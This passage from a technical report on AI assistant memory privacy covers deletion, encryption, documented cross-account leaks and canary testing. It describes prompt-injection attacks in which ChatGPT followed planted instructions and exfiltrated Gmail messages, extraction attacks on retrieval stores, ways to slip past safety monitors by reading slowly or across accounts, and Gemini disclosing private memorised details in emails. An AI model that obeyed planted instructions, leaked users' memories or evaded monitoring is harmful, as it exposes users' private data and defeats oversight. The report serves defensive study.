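If the service has encrypted an item, it can make every copy unreadable, including copies in backups that it can't easily edit, by destroying the key. When Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypted embeddings and then deleted the key, their attack recovered nothing. They warn that the key needs secure deletion, because an ordinary delete command in a SQLite database can leave it on the disk.

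Giving each account its own key works well when someone closes theirs, because destroying the key makes every item and summary in the account unreadable. Removing a single remark is harder, because the assistant may have copied it into items encrypted with other keys. Ameur and colleagues tested this with 71 secrets planted in long conversations, using a 7-billion-parameter model to write the memories. The attacker in their test had every file ever written and the keys still in use after the deletion.

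| Method of deletion | Secrets recovered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 of 71 |
| A separate key for each item or period | 67 of 71 |
| Keys that depend on the item's sources | 0 of 71 |

The last method is their own system, Linera. If a derived item *d* has the parents *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, its key is

*k*(*d*) = H(*k*(*p*₁), …, *k*(*p*ₘ), *s*(*d*))

where H is a function that mixes keys together and *s*(*d*) is a secret value for that item. Destroying the key of Ruth's September message therefore makes every later summary unreadable, even if the service has lost track of where the copies are. To be safe, Linera counts everything the model saw when it wrote an item as a parent. It can't help if Ruth gave the same information in another message, or if someone copied the text out before she deleted it.

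Linera also destroys harmless memories. If a user deletes a random share *p* of messages, a memory written from *f* messages survives with a probability of about (1 − *p*)^*f*. Deleting 1 per cent of messages destroyed 73 per cent of the memories when the model summarised whole sessions and was also given earlier summaries. When the model summarised four messages at a time, the same deletion destroyed 3.8 per cent, close to the predicted 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9 per cent. The service can then rewrite the lost memories from the surviving messages, using one model call for each affected session or group of messages.

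### Who can read memory while the model uses it

Encryption at rest protects data on a disk. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) reports that the major vector database companies encrypt only disks and network connections, so embeddings are readable in the server's working memory and through the query interface. Researchers are working on encrypted search, and *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a scheme that keeps embeddings searchable while cutting the word-overlap score of Vec2Text, an attack that reconstructs text from embeddings, from 83 to 12. But the assistant still has to decrypt the items it recalls, because the model needs readable text.

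| Arrangement | Who can read the items during use |
|---|---|
| Encryption at rest, with the provider's key | The provider's software, and any staff or intruder who can control it |
| A key for each account, held by the provider | The same people, but one stolen key opens only one account |
| A key that the customer controls | The provider's software, for as long as the customer allows it to use the key |
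| Memory on the device, model in the cloud | Software on the device, and the provider for whatever enters the context |
| Memory and model both on the device | Software on the device, including any malware |
| Processing in a hardware enclave | The approved program inside the enclave, but not the operator, if the hardware and checks work |

OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes encryption at rest for business data and an option for customers to control the keys. Neither measure hides the data from OpenAI's systems while they are answering a question. Claude Code's notes are an example of the fourth arrangement, since they are stored on the user's machine but sent to Anthropic's servers when the agent loads them.

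An enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operator's software. Google launched a service that uses enclaves, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, and eWEEK's *Google’s Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple’s Approach to Secure Cloud AI* compares it with Apple's Private Cloud Compute. SiliconANGLE (2025) explains that AMD processors encrypt each program's working memory so that Google's operating system can't read it. The phone connects to the servers only after Google verifies them through attestation, a check of technical data about the system.

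The model runs on Google's AI chips. Google describes the protection there as "comparable to a typical" enclave, so users have to rely more on Google's claims about the part that reads their data. TechInformed reports that an outside auditor validated the initial design. The early uses it lists are suggestions and recording summaries on Pixel phones, not Gemini's memory of past chats.

Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was considering encryption for ChatGPT, probably starting with temporary chats, but had no timeline. OpenAI has also said that client-side encryption, which would hide messages even from the company, is a long-term goal. A model would still have to process the unencrypted message, on the user's device or in an enclave, to answer a question.

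None of these arrangements stops a malicious tool from collecting items through the assistant, as SPORE did.

### Whether less memory makes a worse assistant

The main objection is that people turn memory on because they want the assistant to remember things. Anthropic gives the example of a gluten allergy, which is health data but also something an assistant should know when it plans a week's meals. A blanket 90-day expiry could be dangerous if it deleted Ana's note about her sister's nut allergy. Stronger encryption can also remove features. Organisations that control their own keys on Claude's enterprise plan can't search past chats, because Claude's search can't read the encrypted text.

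But more memory doesn't always give better answers. *FSFM* (2026), a paper on selective forgetting, argues that redundant items get in the way of useful ones, and *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* similarly argues that old tool logs can lead an agent to repeat an earlier solution. Ameur and colleagues found that deleting messages with Linera made answers worse, but rewriting the lost memories restored answer quality. Memories written from four messages at a time, which lost much less after a deletion, also gave better answers than session summaries. These results are about forgetting particular messages in test conversations, so they don't show how a 90-day limit would affect a real user.

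A sensible policy would set expiry by type of item. An allergy or a preferred language can stay until the user removes it, while trip details can be deleted soon after the trip ends. For anything in between, the assistant could ask the user whether to keep the item before it expires, which would take a few seconds and might catch outdated facts.

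## Has separation by account held in deployed services?

Gao and colleagues compared ChatGPT, Claude and Mem0 and found that all three tie stored memory to an account. Mem0 keeps every user's items in the same physical storage and separates them with filters on the user, agent, session and application. ChatGPT's business workspaces add a boundary around the organisation.

No company appears to have publicly confirmed that a memory feature retrieved another user's items. But people have seen strangers' chats and account details several times because a component outside the memory store failed, such as a cache, a web page or a storage bucket. In other cases, the intruder worked inside the victim's own account, where separation between accounts offers no protection.

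### Services that mixed up their users

The best-documented failure of account separation happened on 20 March 2023, a year before ChatGPT had a memory feature. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces it to redis-py, an open-source library through which OpenAI's server fetched user information from a cache.

1. The server sent a request for Ben's information over a connection that all users' requests shared in turn.
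2. Something cancelled the request before the server collected the reply, so the reply stayed in the connection.
3. The server reused the connection for Ana's request and collected Ben's reply.
4. If the reply was the wrong type of data, Ana got an error. If the type matched, she saw Ben's information as if it were hers.

The fault did little harm until 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, when OpenAI made a server change that caused a surge of cancelled requests. Some users then saw the titles of other people's chats, and possibly the first message of a new chat. Over nine hours, the bug may also have exposed payment information of 1.2 per cent of the Plus subscribers active at the time, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of credit cards. OpenAI believes far fewer people's data reached anyone, because another user had to open a misdirected email or a subscription page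 during those hours.

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, patched the library and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. That check matters most for assistant memory, because in 2023 the server requested the right user's data and received someone else's. Of the three safeguards for pooled stores that Lin and colleagues report, only checking who owns the returned data would have caught the error.

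Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, had a similar failure in December 2024. Tangermann's *Character.AI Appears to Have Accidentally Let Users See Each Others’ Chat Histories* collects complaints from people who said the site had logged them into strangers' accounts. The company gave a narrower explanation, reported in Blockchain.News' *Character.AI Discloses Brief User Data Exposure Incident*. It said a homepage update had made some account information visible to others for ten minutes, usually only one section of an account, which could be someone's chats. The company corrected the fault and added safeguards.

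Some users reportedly tried to delete a stranger's account and deleted their own instead. If so, the site was probably showing them a stranger's page while they were still logged in to their own accounts, which supports the company's version.

On 1 May 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, released a server that let AI assistants read customers' work data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. UpGuard (2025) reports that the server apparently had a bug from the first day, which Asana found on 4 June. For nearly five weeks, people using the server could potentially have seen other organisations' data, including task details, comments and uploaded files. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate that about 1,000 customers were affected.

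Asana took the connector offline and corrected the code. It notified customers on 16 June and offered them logs. According to SANS's *NewsBites*, it also reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect manually. There was no sign that anyone had viewed another organisation's data. Lyons reported in The Register that Asana's incident report didn't explain the coding error, so outsiders can't tell whether it involved a missing account check, a cache or something else.

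Asana asked customers to delete any data that wasn't theirs. An assistant with persistent memory would make that harder, because it might have saved a competitor's deadline in memory and could keep recalling it after Asana fixed the connector.

### Storage that strangers could open

Several smaller AI services left stored chats where people could access them without going through the assistant. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews found a publicly accessible online storage bucket belonging to 302.ai, which sells access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models through one service. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the bucket held 17.6 million files, and that images, video and audio made up most of the data.

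More than 144,000 of the files were chat logs, some with home addresses and dates of birth. Another 26,000 or so were archives containing conversation summaries, prompts and attached files. Of everything in the bucket, the summaries most resemble memory items, though it isn't clear whether an assistant ever reused them. The data went offline after Cybernews contacted the company. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental but couldn't be sure of the cause, and it found no evidence that criminals had copied the data.

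The exposure at Chat & Ask AI, an app that connects users to several companies' models, was much larger. A researcher known as Harry could read 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. The app stored complete chat histories in Google's Firebase platform, with settings that let almost anyone register as an authenticated user and read them. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* reports that Harry alerted the developer, Codeway, on 20 January 2026, and Codeway fixed the problem across its apps within hours.

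The AI toy maker Bondu made a similar mistake. Its web portal showed children's conversations to anyone with a Gmail account until researchers found the gap and the company closed it, according to OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). Both services checked that visitors had signed in, but not that the records belonged to them.

Similar exposures have happened before. WotNot, which builds chatbots for businesses, left 346,000 customer files open in a storage bucket in 2024, including identity documents and medical records. In a statement quoted in Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files*, the company said it had changed the bucket's permissions for a particular use and failed to check who could then read it. Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* describes an open server at Vyro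 AI, which makes image and chat apps. The server held several days of logs, including users' prompts and login tokens. Anyone who copied a token could have opened that user's account, and separation by account would not have stopped them.

### Intruders inside the right account

Criminals can get login tokens without a server leak. Antipov (2026) writes in *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой*, a Russian news report from September, that credentials for AI accounts at 80,000 organisations had appeared in the logs of password-stealing malware. The figure doesn't show how many thieves used the credentials or read anyone's memory. Changing the password may not remove someone who already has an open session.

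A month later, the security company Parameter demonstrated a way to act as a signed-in user without stealing a password. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) explains that ChatGPT can write a small web page and display it in a restricted frame that can't read the user's account. But the frame could still send messages to the main ChatGPT page, where a mathematics library accepted messages from any sender and displayed what they contained. Parameter combined this with a script from an outside site that ChatGPT trusted, which let it run its own code in the victim's session.

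Parameter put everything the attack needed into one conversation and published it with ChatGPT's ordinary sharing feature. When a signed-in user opened the link, code in the shared conversation could list the user's conversations, read a private one and send it to an outside server. In the final version of the attack, the victim didn't have to click anything else. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 26 October 2026. It rated the flaw P1, which Bugcrowd, the site where researchers report such flaws to OpenAI, labels critical.

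An account filter that worked correctly would still have released the private chat, because the request came from its owner's session. Goyal doesn't describe reading saved memories, but code that could act as the user anywhere on the site could presumably have opened those too.

### A shared clipboard between two accounts

In September 2026, Check Point Research reported an attack that used two ChatGPT accounts and an internal server both could reach. ChatGPT runs code in containers, isolated environments that aren't supposed to communicate with one another. Each container installs software from a package server inside OpenAI. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that a container could attach text to an entry on that server, where a container from any other account could read it.

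The attacker left instructions there, then sent the victim a prompt or a shared conversation that led ChatGPT to look for them. ChatGPT followed the instructions using the victim's permissions while answering an ordinary question. In the demonstration, ChatGPT read emails from the victim's connected Gmail account and wrote them to the package server, where the attacker's session collected them.

The attack could also reach chat history and files, according to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026). The only visible clue was a label beside the answer, which ChatGPT recorded after it had read the data. OpenAI has since taken the package server out of service. The only time the attack is known to have read anyone's Gmail was in Check Point's demonstration, although TechRadar's headline suggests otherwise. According to Security Arsenal, a security company's blog, nobody had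 reported real attacks when it published its analysis.

Separation by account failed only after retrieval. ChatGPT correctly retrieved the victim's data for the victim's own session, but the package server then carried that data into another account. Testing only the memory database would miss this failure. Any internal service that two accounts can both write to and read from needs the same checks as the database.

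Six months earlier, Check Point Research had found another outgoing channel, a hidden path from the same kind of container to the public internet (*ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel*, 2026). One malicious prompt could make an ordinary conversation send out the user's messages and uploaded files. The attack did not need a second ChatGPT account, so account separation was not involved.

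### Cases that involved memory itself

*FORGETMENOT* (2026), published in November, is the clearest recent test of a memory feature. It planted personal details in the memories of commercial assistants, including Google's Gemini. When Gemini sent emails, it disclosed 59 of the details (71 per cent) to recipients at least once, although the conversations hadn't supplied them. The overall leakage rate was 31.9 per cent. Gemini disclosed only 10 per cent of identifiers, but it revealed a home address, immigration status, a miscarriage and heavy drinking.

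The researchers call this a proof of concept, so it doesn't show how often Gemini's ordinary emails contain something private. As in the memory attacks by Rehberger, Radware, Paul and Tenable, the account filter wasn't at fault.

Separating accounts may not protect a user's data from other assistants within the same account. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a post about custom versions of the assistant called GPTs, found that each user had a separate container for running code, but all of that user's GPTs shared it. A GPT from an unknown developer could therefore read or overwrite files that the user had given to another GPT. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024.

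These cases could mean that the account filters on memory are sound, or only that researchers had easier attacks available. Someone who can get an assistant to send out its user's memories has little reason to look for a rare fault in the database.

### Which protections would have stopped each case

In the table, "seen" means that someone other than the owner read real users' data, either by accident or during an investigation. "Open" means that others could have read it, but no one is confirmed to have done so to cause harm.

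| Cause and case | Evidence | Account separation | Protection that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-up users: ChatGPT in 2023, Character.AI in 2024 | Seen | Bypassed | Account check on the data returned |
| Mixed-up users: Asana in 2025 | Open | Failed in the connector | Account check in the connector |
| Open database or portal: Chat & Ask AI, Bondu | Seen | Absent | Account check on every record |
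| Open files or server: 302.ai, WotNot, Vyro AI | Open, and seen by researchers | Bypassed | Encryption with keys kept elsewhere; storing less would have reduced the damage |
| Stolen logins | Credentials stolen, use unknown | Irrelevant | None of the five; an alarm on bulk access could limit the theft |
| Code in the victim's session: Parameter | Demonstration | Irrelevant | None of the five; an alarm on bulk access could limit the theft |
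| Data sent between containers: Check Point, September 2026 | Demonstration | Irrelevant to retrieval, bypassed in sending | Control of outgoing channels |
| Data sent to the internet: Check Point, March 2026 | Demonstration | Irrelevant | Control of outgoing channels |
| Memory in emails: Gemini | Experiment | Irrelevant | Audience rule, or labels on outgoing data |
| Files shared between GPTs | Demonstration | Held, but too broad | Separate permissions for each GPT |

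Encryption helps protect publicly readable files only if the application encrypts them before storing them. A cloud service that encrypts its disks will still decrypt a file for anyone with permission to read it, and at 302.ai everyone had that permission.

Alarms on bulk access would have missed the 2023 bug, because each user probably saw only a few of another user's chat titles. They should have worked much better at Chat & Ask AI, where Harry extracted about a million messages from 60,000 users. Codeway reportedly fixed the fault after he contacted the company, which suggests that no alarm had prompted it to act earlier.

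The way people find these problems partly explains why account separation appears to matter most for accidents in the table, and outgoing controls for attacks. Users notice when a stranger's chats appear on their screen, while researchers look for attacks and publish the ones that work.

### What the public record leaves out

Companies don't have to publish every fault, so one that a company finds and fixes internally may never become public. Researchers can't always publish what they find either. One person who reported a possible leak to OpenAI in 2026 was at first allowed to say only that he had submitted a report and received an award. Open storage is probably overrepresented among published faults, because anyone can scan the internet for it, while a faulty filter inside a service is visible only to its staff and the users it affects.

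Reports of incidents also rarely include the total number of services or users, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. The best exception is Harry's scan of other apps, in which 103 of 200 iOS apps had the same Firebase weakness as Chat & Ask AI. Hackread doesn't say how he chose the apps, so that rate can't be applied to AI assistants in general. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 per cent is also useful, although it covers only one group of users in one nine-hour period.

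A statement that nobody found evidence of theft also depends on the logs, because a theft may leave no evidence if the service didn't record who read the files. Search engines had indexed Vyro AI's server months before researchers reported it, so other people had time to copy the contents.

### A real leak or an invented answer

Even after an investigation, it can be hard to tell whether a report describes a real leak, because a language model can make up convincing details about a person who doesn't exist. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes receiving what looked like another person's medical records during ordinary use of ChatGPT. Reviewers closed the report as not reproducible but later reopened it, saying that an internal review had validated a technical issue that "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed the issue, rated it P1 and paid $2,000.

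Uzonyi writes in his summary that OpenAI confirmed the records belonged to another user, but according to his chronology, OpenAI acknowledged only that the output appeared to contain sensitive information unrelated to his conversation. It did not confirm that the information was authentic or came from anyone's account. Uzonyi suggests two possible causes, a mix-up in a cache of processed prompts and a missing account filter in file search, but he tested neither. The priority rating and the fix make a real leak more plausible but don't prove that one occurred.

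In 2025, another researcher reported a leak and then withdrew the claim. A transcription model had returned a detailed financial report on an obscure Kazakh company. The report seemed too specific to be invented. OpenAI explained that recordings over a certain length had reached the model as an empty request, so it had generated text from a random starting point. When the researcher checked, most of the figures were suspiciously round and didn't match public accounts.

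Reports on user forums are usually harder to judge.

- In *Major Privacy Issue*, a ChatGPT user asked for the last message they had sent and got one they said they had never written. The model could have received another user's message or made one up.
- In *GPT referenced information from a completely separate conversation history*, a user pretended to be called Bob in one chat and then found ChatGPT using the name in another. A second user suggested that the account's own memory was the cause, which seems much more likely than a leak.
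- In *Critical*, a user reports that a deleted prompt in Google AI Studio reappeared in a different Google account. The links offered as evidence have the form Google uses for two accounts signed in on one browser, so both accounts may belong to the same person.

### How planted facts settle the question

A planted fact can separate these explanations because the tester knows where it came from and can make it almost impossible to guess. The reasoning follows from Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change the odds:

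odds of a leak after seeing the text = odds before × P(text | leak) / P(text | invention)

If Ben's assistant mentions a sister called Maria with diabetes, the last term might not be small. The name and the illness are both common, so a model could easily generate the combination without a leak, and the mention is weak evidence of one.

Suppose instead that a tester tells the assistant in Ana's account about a boat whose name is eight randomly chosen letters. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, such names, and because the choice was random, any single guess by the model has only a 1 in 209 billion chance of being right. If the name then appears in Ben's account, a leak is about 21,000 times as likely as a lucky guess, even if a leak seemed a million times less likely than no leak beforehand and would reveal this particular item only one time in ten.

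That conclusion is justified only if the tester never types the name into Ben's account, since the model could then repeat it from the question or from Ben's own memory. The two accounts must also use separate browsers and share no files or projects.

Researchers differ in how they write planted facts. *ContextLeak* (2025) uses 64 random hexadecimal digits in one test and false statements in another, such as that the sun rises in the west. A model couldn't guess the digits by luck, but a memory system might filter them out as not worth saving. A false statement looks more natural, but a model could produce it even without a leak. Putting a random name in an ordinary sentence avoids both problems.

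The scoring can be simple. For a planted string *w* and an output *S*, *CanaryBench* (2026), which tests summaries of groups of conversations, uses

leaked(*w*, *S*) = 1 if *w* appears word for word in *S*, and 0 otherwise

This gives very few false alarms but would miss an encoded copy or an answer that says only that somebody's aunt owns a boat. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) ignores punctuation and decodes one common format before looking for its planted 16-character secrets. A tester checking account separation can avoid much of this difficulty by inspecting the context directly, as in the two-account tests described earlier.

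If one account's content appears in another account even once, there is a leak, but finding none rules out leaks only on the paths and at the times tested. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) applied the method in November to web pages that AI services fetch and reuse across accounts. One account asked about a page whose content depended on its personal link. Five minutes later, a second account asked about the same page, first with a different link and then with the personal part removed. The second account never received the first account's content from OpenAI, xAI or Anthropic.

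That is reassuring about one kind of cache. The researchers used the companies' developer interfaces, not their consumer apps, and they didn't test memory stores, or pages personalised by cookies or other information sent with a request. A test can also miss a leak that starts later. A test of ChatGPT on 19 March 2023 would probably have found nothing, because the surge in cancelled requests began the next morning. The canary records described earlier avoid this problem because they stay in the live service.

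Planting facts can't help resolve an old report such as Uzonyi's, because nobody planted any beforehand. Only the provider can investigate it properly, by searching its stored data for the disputed text and checking which items entered the context. Uzonyi recommends that someone with access to those records do this before closing such a report as unreproducible. If the log shows no items from another account, the provider should still check the caches, because in the 2023 failure the server's request was for the right user.

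## Can bulk extraction be told from ordinary use?

In the Chat & Ask AI case, one researcher took messages from 60,000 people, which no honest customer would do. Most extraction would be harder to recognise, because each request can look ordinary.

*NEXUS* (2026) offers some evidence that the pattern of requests can reveal bulk extraction. It describes a safety monitor for agents that use tools, tested on 120 sessions written by the researchers. In 95 of them, the session became unsafe over several steps, for example by asking for slightly more sensitive data each time. The monitor missed all 95 when it checked each step separately, but caught them all when it kept track of the session. It raised no false alarms in the other 25 sessions, which were legitimate. With so few legitimate sessions, however, the 95 per cent confidence interval allows for a false-alarm rate of up to 14 per cent.

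### Six attacks and four defences

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (February 2026) compares attacks and defences under the same conditions on four collections: patients' conversations with doctors, emails from the energy company Enron, Harry Potter text and a Pokémon encyclopedia.

Three of the six attacks select subjects using random words, sentences or points in the embedding space. DGEA steers each input away from what it has already extracted. CopyBreak alternates between new subjects and text that is probably next to a passage it has already extracted. All five add the same explicit instruction to repeat the retrieved text. The sixth, IKEA, uses only natural-sounding questions.

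The benchmark tests four defences:

- A query block has a language model read each input and reject it before retrieval if it seems intended to extract data.
- A minimum similarity score excludes items that match the input poorly.
- A standing instruction tells the model not to reveal private or raw text.
- A summary rule tells the model to summarise only what the question needs.

Five measures show where an attack succeeds or fails. One is the range of items retrieved, two compare the answer with the retrieved text (by meaning and by wording), and one is the share of inputs that get an informative answer. The fifth combines retrieval and copying:

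combined score = different items retrieved and reproduced / all items retrieved, counting repeats

For example, if 200 inputs retrieve three items each, a score of 58 per cent means the attacker got about 350 different items. The table gives the combined score, in per cent, for the medical conversations.

| Attack | No defence | Standing instruction | Summary rule | Minimum similarity | Query block |
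|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 14.7 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Random sentences | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Random embeddings | 41.0 | 28.7 | 10.8 | 7.7 | 0 |
| DGEA | 58.2 | 42.7 | 12.8 | 4.7 | 0 |
| CopyBreak | 22.5 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0 |
| IKEA | 8.8 | 3.0 | 8.5 | 4.0 | 9.2 |

The other defences worked very differently from one collection to the next. These are the average combined scores of the five open attacks.

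| Collection | No defence | Standing instruction | Summary rule | Minimum similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 28.1 | 20.6 | 7.8 | 6.1 |
| Enron emails | 46.2 | 19.6 | 7.5 | 39.2 |
| Harry Potter | 37.0 | 35.6 | 27.8 | 24.8 |
| Pokémon | 26.1 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 2.7 |

The standing instruction hardly protected the Harry Potter text, probably because the model did not treat it as private. A minimum similarity score worked well for the medical conversations but badly for the emails. Raising the minimum to 0.5 or more stopped nearly every attack, but it also kept the assistant from retrieving much of what honest users needed.

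The query block stopped all five open attacks on every collection, but these attacks share one instruction, and the blocker only had to recognise it. The block made almost no difference to the IKEA attack, which still got informative answers to between 93 and 100 per cent of its questions. None of the five measures counts honest requests that a defence refuses, so the results don't show how often the block would refuse ordinary users.

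### When the attacker asks ordinary questions

*Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack called IKEA. The attacker starts with a subject the store is likely to cover and asks about it in ordinary language. Software records which questions got useful answers, then moves to related subjects that those answers suggest. No single question contains a request for stored text, so a filter for suspicious wording does not detect the attack.

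In a test with 256 questions on medical conversations, IKEA's extraction efficiency was 88 per cent even with three input defences combined, while the three older attacks scored zero. Much of the gap between IKEA's 88 per cent and the benchmark's 9.2 per cent probably comes from the scoring. In the benchmark, IKEA retrieved a wide range of medical items, but few of its answers were close enough to the originals to count as reproduced. Wang and colleagues also found only about 27 per cent overlap in wording, although the answers kept much of the meaning.

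Xie and colleagues leave attacks that use targeted questions out of their tests of CanaryRAG, partly because such questions are a very inefficient way to reconstruct a large collection. But a personal store of 200 items is small enough to cover this way.

Attackers can also disguise a direct request for stored text. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks on assistants that search document collections. A detector of suspicious intent limited five of them to less than 1 per cent of the most they could have extracted, and the sixth to 2 per cent. When the researchers disguised the copying as part of a harmless task, the best attack extracted 60 per cent despite the detector. Adding a check on the assistant's output reduced the highest figure to 30 per cent.

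Those tests used DeepSeek-V3, but newer models didn't refuse reliably either. With no added defence, the strongest attack on the Enron emails extracted 83 per cent of the maximum from GPT-5.1 and 88 per cent from Gemini 3 Flash. Models that followed instructions better also tended to leak more, so better models may not solve the problem.

A series of questions might reveal extraction even when each question looks innocent. Wang and colleagues tested this with two detectors, one trained on sequences of questions from attackers and human users, and the other designed to detect drift in meaning. Both caught nearly all of two older attacks. When both were set to flag 1 per cent of honest use, the sequence detector caught 3 per cent of IKEA's attacks and the drift detector caught none. At 10 per cent, they caught 24 and 11 per cent respectively. The test covered only two detectors, but it is the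 most direct so far of the claim that extraction can be detected from a pattern of questions, and the result is discouraging.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms, because theft is rare and ordinary use is not. Suppose a provider has 10 million active accounts a day, and thieves extract memory from 100 of them. Its detector catches 95 per cent of extractions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest accounts. With *N* accounts, *n* extractions, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

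*nd* / (*nd* + (*N* − *n*)*f*)

The detector raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only 0.9 per cent of its alarms are real.

A second signal can change this a lot. Suppose it detects 80 per cent of extractions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest accounts, and the provider acts only when both signals appear.

| Rule | Real extractions flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
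|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Both signals, independent | 76 | 100 | 43% |
| Both signals, when 30% of the people wrongly flagged by the first also set off the second | 76 | 3,000 | 2.5% |

The second signal is much worse than the first on its own, and requiring both misses 24 extractions instead of 5. But if the two signals are independent, requiring both makes an alarm nearly 50 times as likely to be real. The number of items read and the share of the store read are not independent, because anyone who reads a lot will score high on both. A planted canary record or an unfamiliar recipient would be a better second signal.

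The recipient matters because an honest assistant and a hijacked one can perform the same operations. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* tested its detector on harmless sessions in which agents recalled meeting times or deadlines and emailed them to their own team. The detector flagged agents for recalling something and then sending a message, which the task required. It didn't check the recipient's address, the only thing that distinguished this work from theft. The study had planned 4,160 such sessions across 13 models, and the false-alarm rate depended on how each model tended to behave.

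Published false-alarm rates can also look better than they are. CanaryRAG's rate of 0.08 to 0.15 per cent is close to the rate in the example, but it applies to each question. At 0.1 per cent a question, if every account asked 20 questions a day, about 2 per cent of them, or nearly 200,000 of the 10 million, would have a false alarm each day. Waiting for three alarms on the same account in a day would reduce that to about 11 accounts if false alarms were independent, but they probably aren't.

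How much false alarms matter depends on how the service responds to them. A precision of 1 per cent is unworkable if an investigator spends ten minutes on each of the 10,000, because that takes about 1,670 hours of work every day. It is tolerable if the service only asks users to confirm their identity, because an average honest account will get that request once in 1,000 days.

### Heavy use by honest people

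The people who would get most of the false alarms don't show up in the average. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to go through everything it remembers and write a review of her year. At three items per retrieval, reading all 200 items takes at least 67 retrievals, more than the 54 that the thief in the earlier example needed to take 80 per cent of the store.

An agent can read even more. If it works on 40 small jobs in a day and makes ten tool calls for each, it may search memory 400 times. Many searches will return the same items, but the agent could easily read most of the store while doing what Ana asked.

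| Activity | Share of the store read | Where the items go | What could help to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's review of her year | Nearly all | Her own screen | She asked for it, on a device she often uses |
| Ana's move to another assistant | All | A company that has never received her data | She confirms the move separately |
| An agent planning her house move all day | Perhaps most | Movers, banks and energy suppliers | Each recipient gets only items relevant to its job |
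| A thief with her login token | Nearly all | The thief's screen | Possibly a new device or location |
| A hostile weather service | Perhaps most | One outside server | It receives items that have nothing to do with the weather |

Volume alone would put all five in the same group. Moving to another assistant is particularly hard to classify because it combines complete coverage, high speed and a new recipient, which are otherwise good signs of theft. A thief would be hardest to detect when asking for a review of the year. If malware lets the thief work through Ana's own laptop, the device will also look legitimate.

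The service could raise Ana's threshold based on her history of heavy reading. That would interrupt her less often, but it would also let a thief read more from her account than from a light user's before reaching the threshold.

### Reading slowly, in parts or selectively

A patient thief can stay within the range of ordinary use. In the earlier example, Ana's assistant read 24 different items in a week. A thief who took 20 new items a week would have 160 after eight weeks, without exceeding the assistant's count in any week.

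Counting over a longer period helps only if the provider can tell the thief's retrievals from Ana's. A weather service has its own running total, and even a slow rise to 80 per cent coverage would be absurd. Someone using Ana's session adds to her total, which may approach 100 per cent over a year of honest use anyway, so her coverage becomes less useful for detecting theft the longer the provider counts.

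An attacker can evade a detector that resets with each session by splitting the extraction across several sessions. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, describe this weakness in their defence against people who copy a language model by questioning it. Their suspicion score combines question length, certain keywords and activity in the session. With their settings, length and keywords can't trigger the defence without sustained activity, so splitting the questions across sessions delays it. The activity term also raises the score of an honest user who asks questions all afternoon.

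An attacker can also use several accounts. Extra accounts don't help against a personal store that only Ana's account can read, but they are a serious problem for a store that many employees share. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, studied the same problem in hacking. They split harmful jobs into innocent-looking tasks for separate accounts, and a standard monitor caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks. Their own monitor groups similar requests from different accounts and sends a group to a second model once enough suspicion has built up. It caught more than 80 per cent of the attacks but wrongly refused something in 2 to 3 per cent of harmless conversations. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

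Selective theft is even harder to detect. If a thief wants only Ana's diagnosis, home address and one password, two or three retrievals may be enough, and Ana's assistant makes that many in a normal morning. The service could give sensitive items more weight, so that reading one password counts as much as reading 50 preferences. That might catch a tool that reads a password it doesn't need. It wouldn't help with the diagnosis, because the assistant may properly recall it whenever Ana asks about exercise, travel insurance or food.

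### One owner, one company or many accounts

Detection offers limited protection for a single personal store when the attacker appears to be the owner. It can often catch a crude attempt to copy everything, but it will occasionally require honest users to confirm who they are. It works better against a third-party tool, because the tool's task limits what it should receive. The store needs the other protections against a thief who wants only a few items, because the theft will usually be over before there is any pattern to detect.

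Monitoring is more practical for a company's shared store. If 500 employees use it and the false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent per person per working day, there will be one false alarm every two working days, or about 125 a year. With one real extraction a year, fewer than 1 per cent of alarms will be real, as in the example with 10 million accounts. But one security employee can investigate them all, and can ask a colleague why a payroll clerk needed the notes on 90 clients. IKEA-style questions would still be hard to catch, particularly from someone whose job covers the subject.

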